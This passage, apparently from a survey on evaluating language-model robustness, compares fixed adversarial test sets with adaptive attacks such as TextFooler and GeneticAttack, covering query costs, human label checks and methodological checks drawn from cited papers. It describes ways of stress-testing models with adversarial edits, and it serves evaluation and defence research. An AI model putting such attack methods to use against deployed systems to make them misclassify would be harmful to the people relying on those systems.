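| Bias | Favours models unlike the surrogates | No surrogate, but a weak search flatters the model |
| Leakage | A growing risk once the items are public | Low if the source sentences are new |

Attacking a small classifier takes little computing time. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured 0.7 seconds per example for TextFooler and 0.15 for DeepWordBug, so TextFooler could attack 1,000 sentences in about twelve minutes. With a large commercial model, the tester pays for each query. At the rates Morris and colleagues measured, attacking 1,000 short reviews takes about 77,000 queries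 with TextFooler and more than three million with GeneticAttack, compared with 4,978 to run the whole AdvGLUE test set.

Checking the labels takes even more work. If an attack succeeds on 1,000 sentences and five people vote on each, that is 5,000 votes per model. Repeating this for the 121 models in aiXamine would take 605,000 votes for a single attack.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each defence needs its own attack. If so, expert time is the hardest requirement to reduce. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, if developers change a defence after the evaluation, the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the new version. Most language models have no special defence against edited text, so rerunning a standard attack program may be a fairer test of them than of defended image classifiers, though the score is still only an upper bound on robustness.

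Adaptive attacks allow checks that a stored list of attacked examples doesn't. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises testers to confirm that attacks succeed more often as their limits are loosened, and that an adaptive attack succeeds more often than any other kind. If it doesn't, the search is probably faulty. The paper also recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of guessing once the changes are large enough. This check is less reliable for text because a large enough edit changes the correct label.

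A fixed set of attacked examples is better for diagnosis than an adaptive attack. Because every model sees the same typos, synonyms and distractions, a developer can find out which kind of edit causes errors and run the same test again after changing the model. The results of an adaptive attack depend on both the model's weaknesses and which edits the search method tends to find.

Bowman and Dahl propose that developers test often on an ordinary benchmark whose examples were not chosen because a model failed on them, and that organisers also hold occasional competitions in which people look for valid examples that fool each system. The competitions would compare how hard it is to find such examples for each system, which a list of another model's failures cannot measure.
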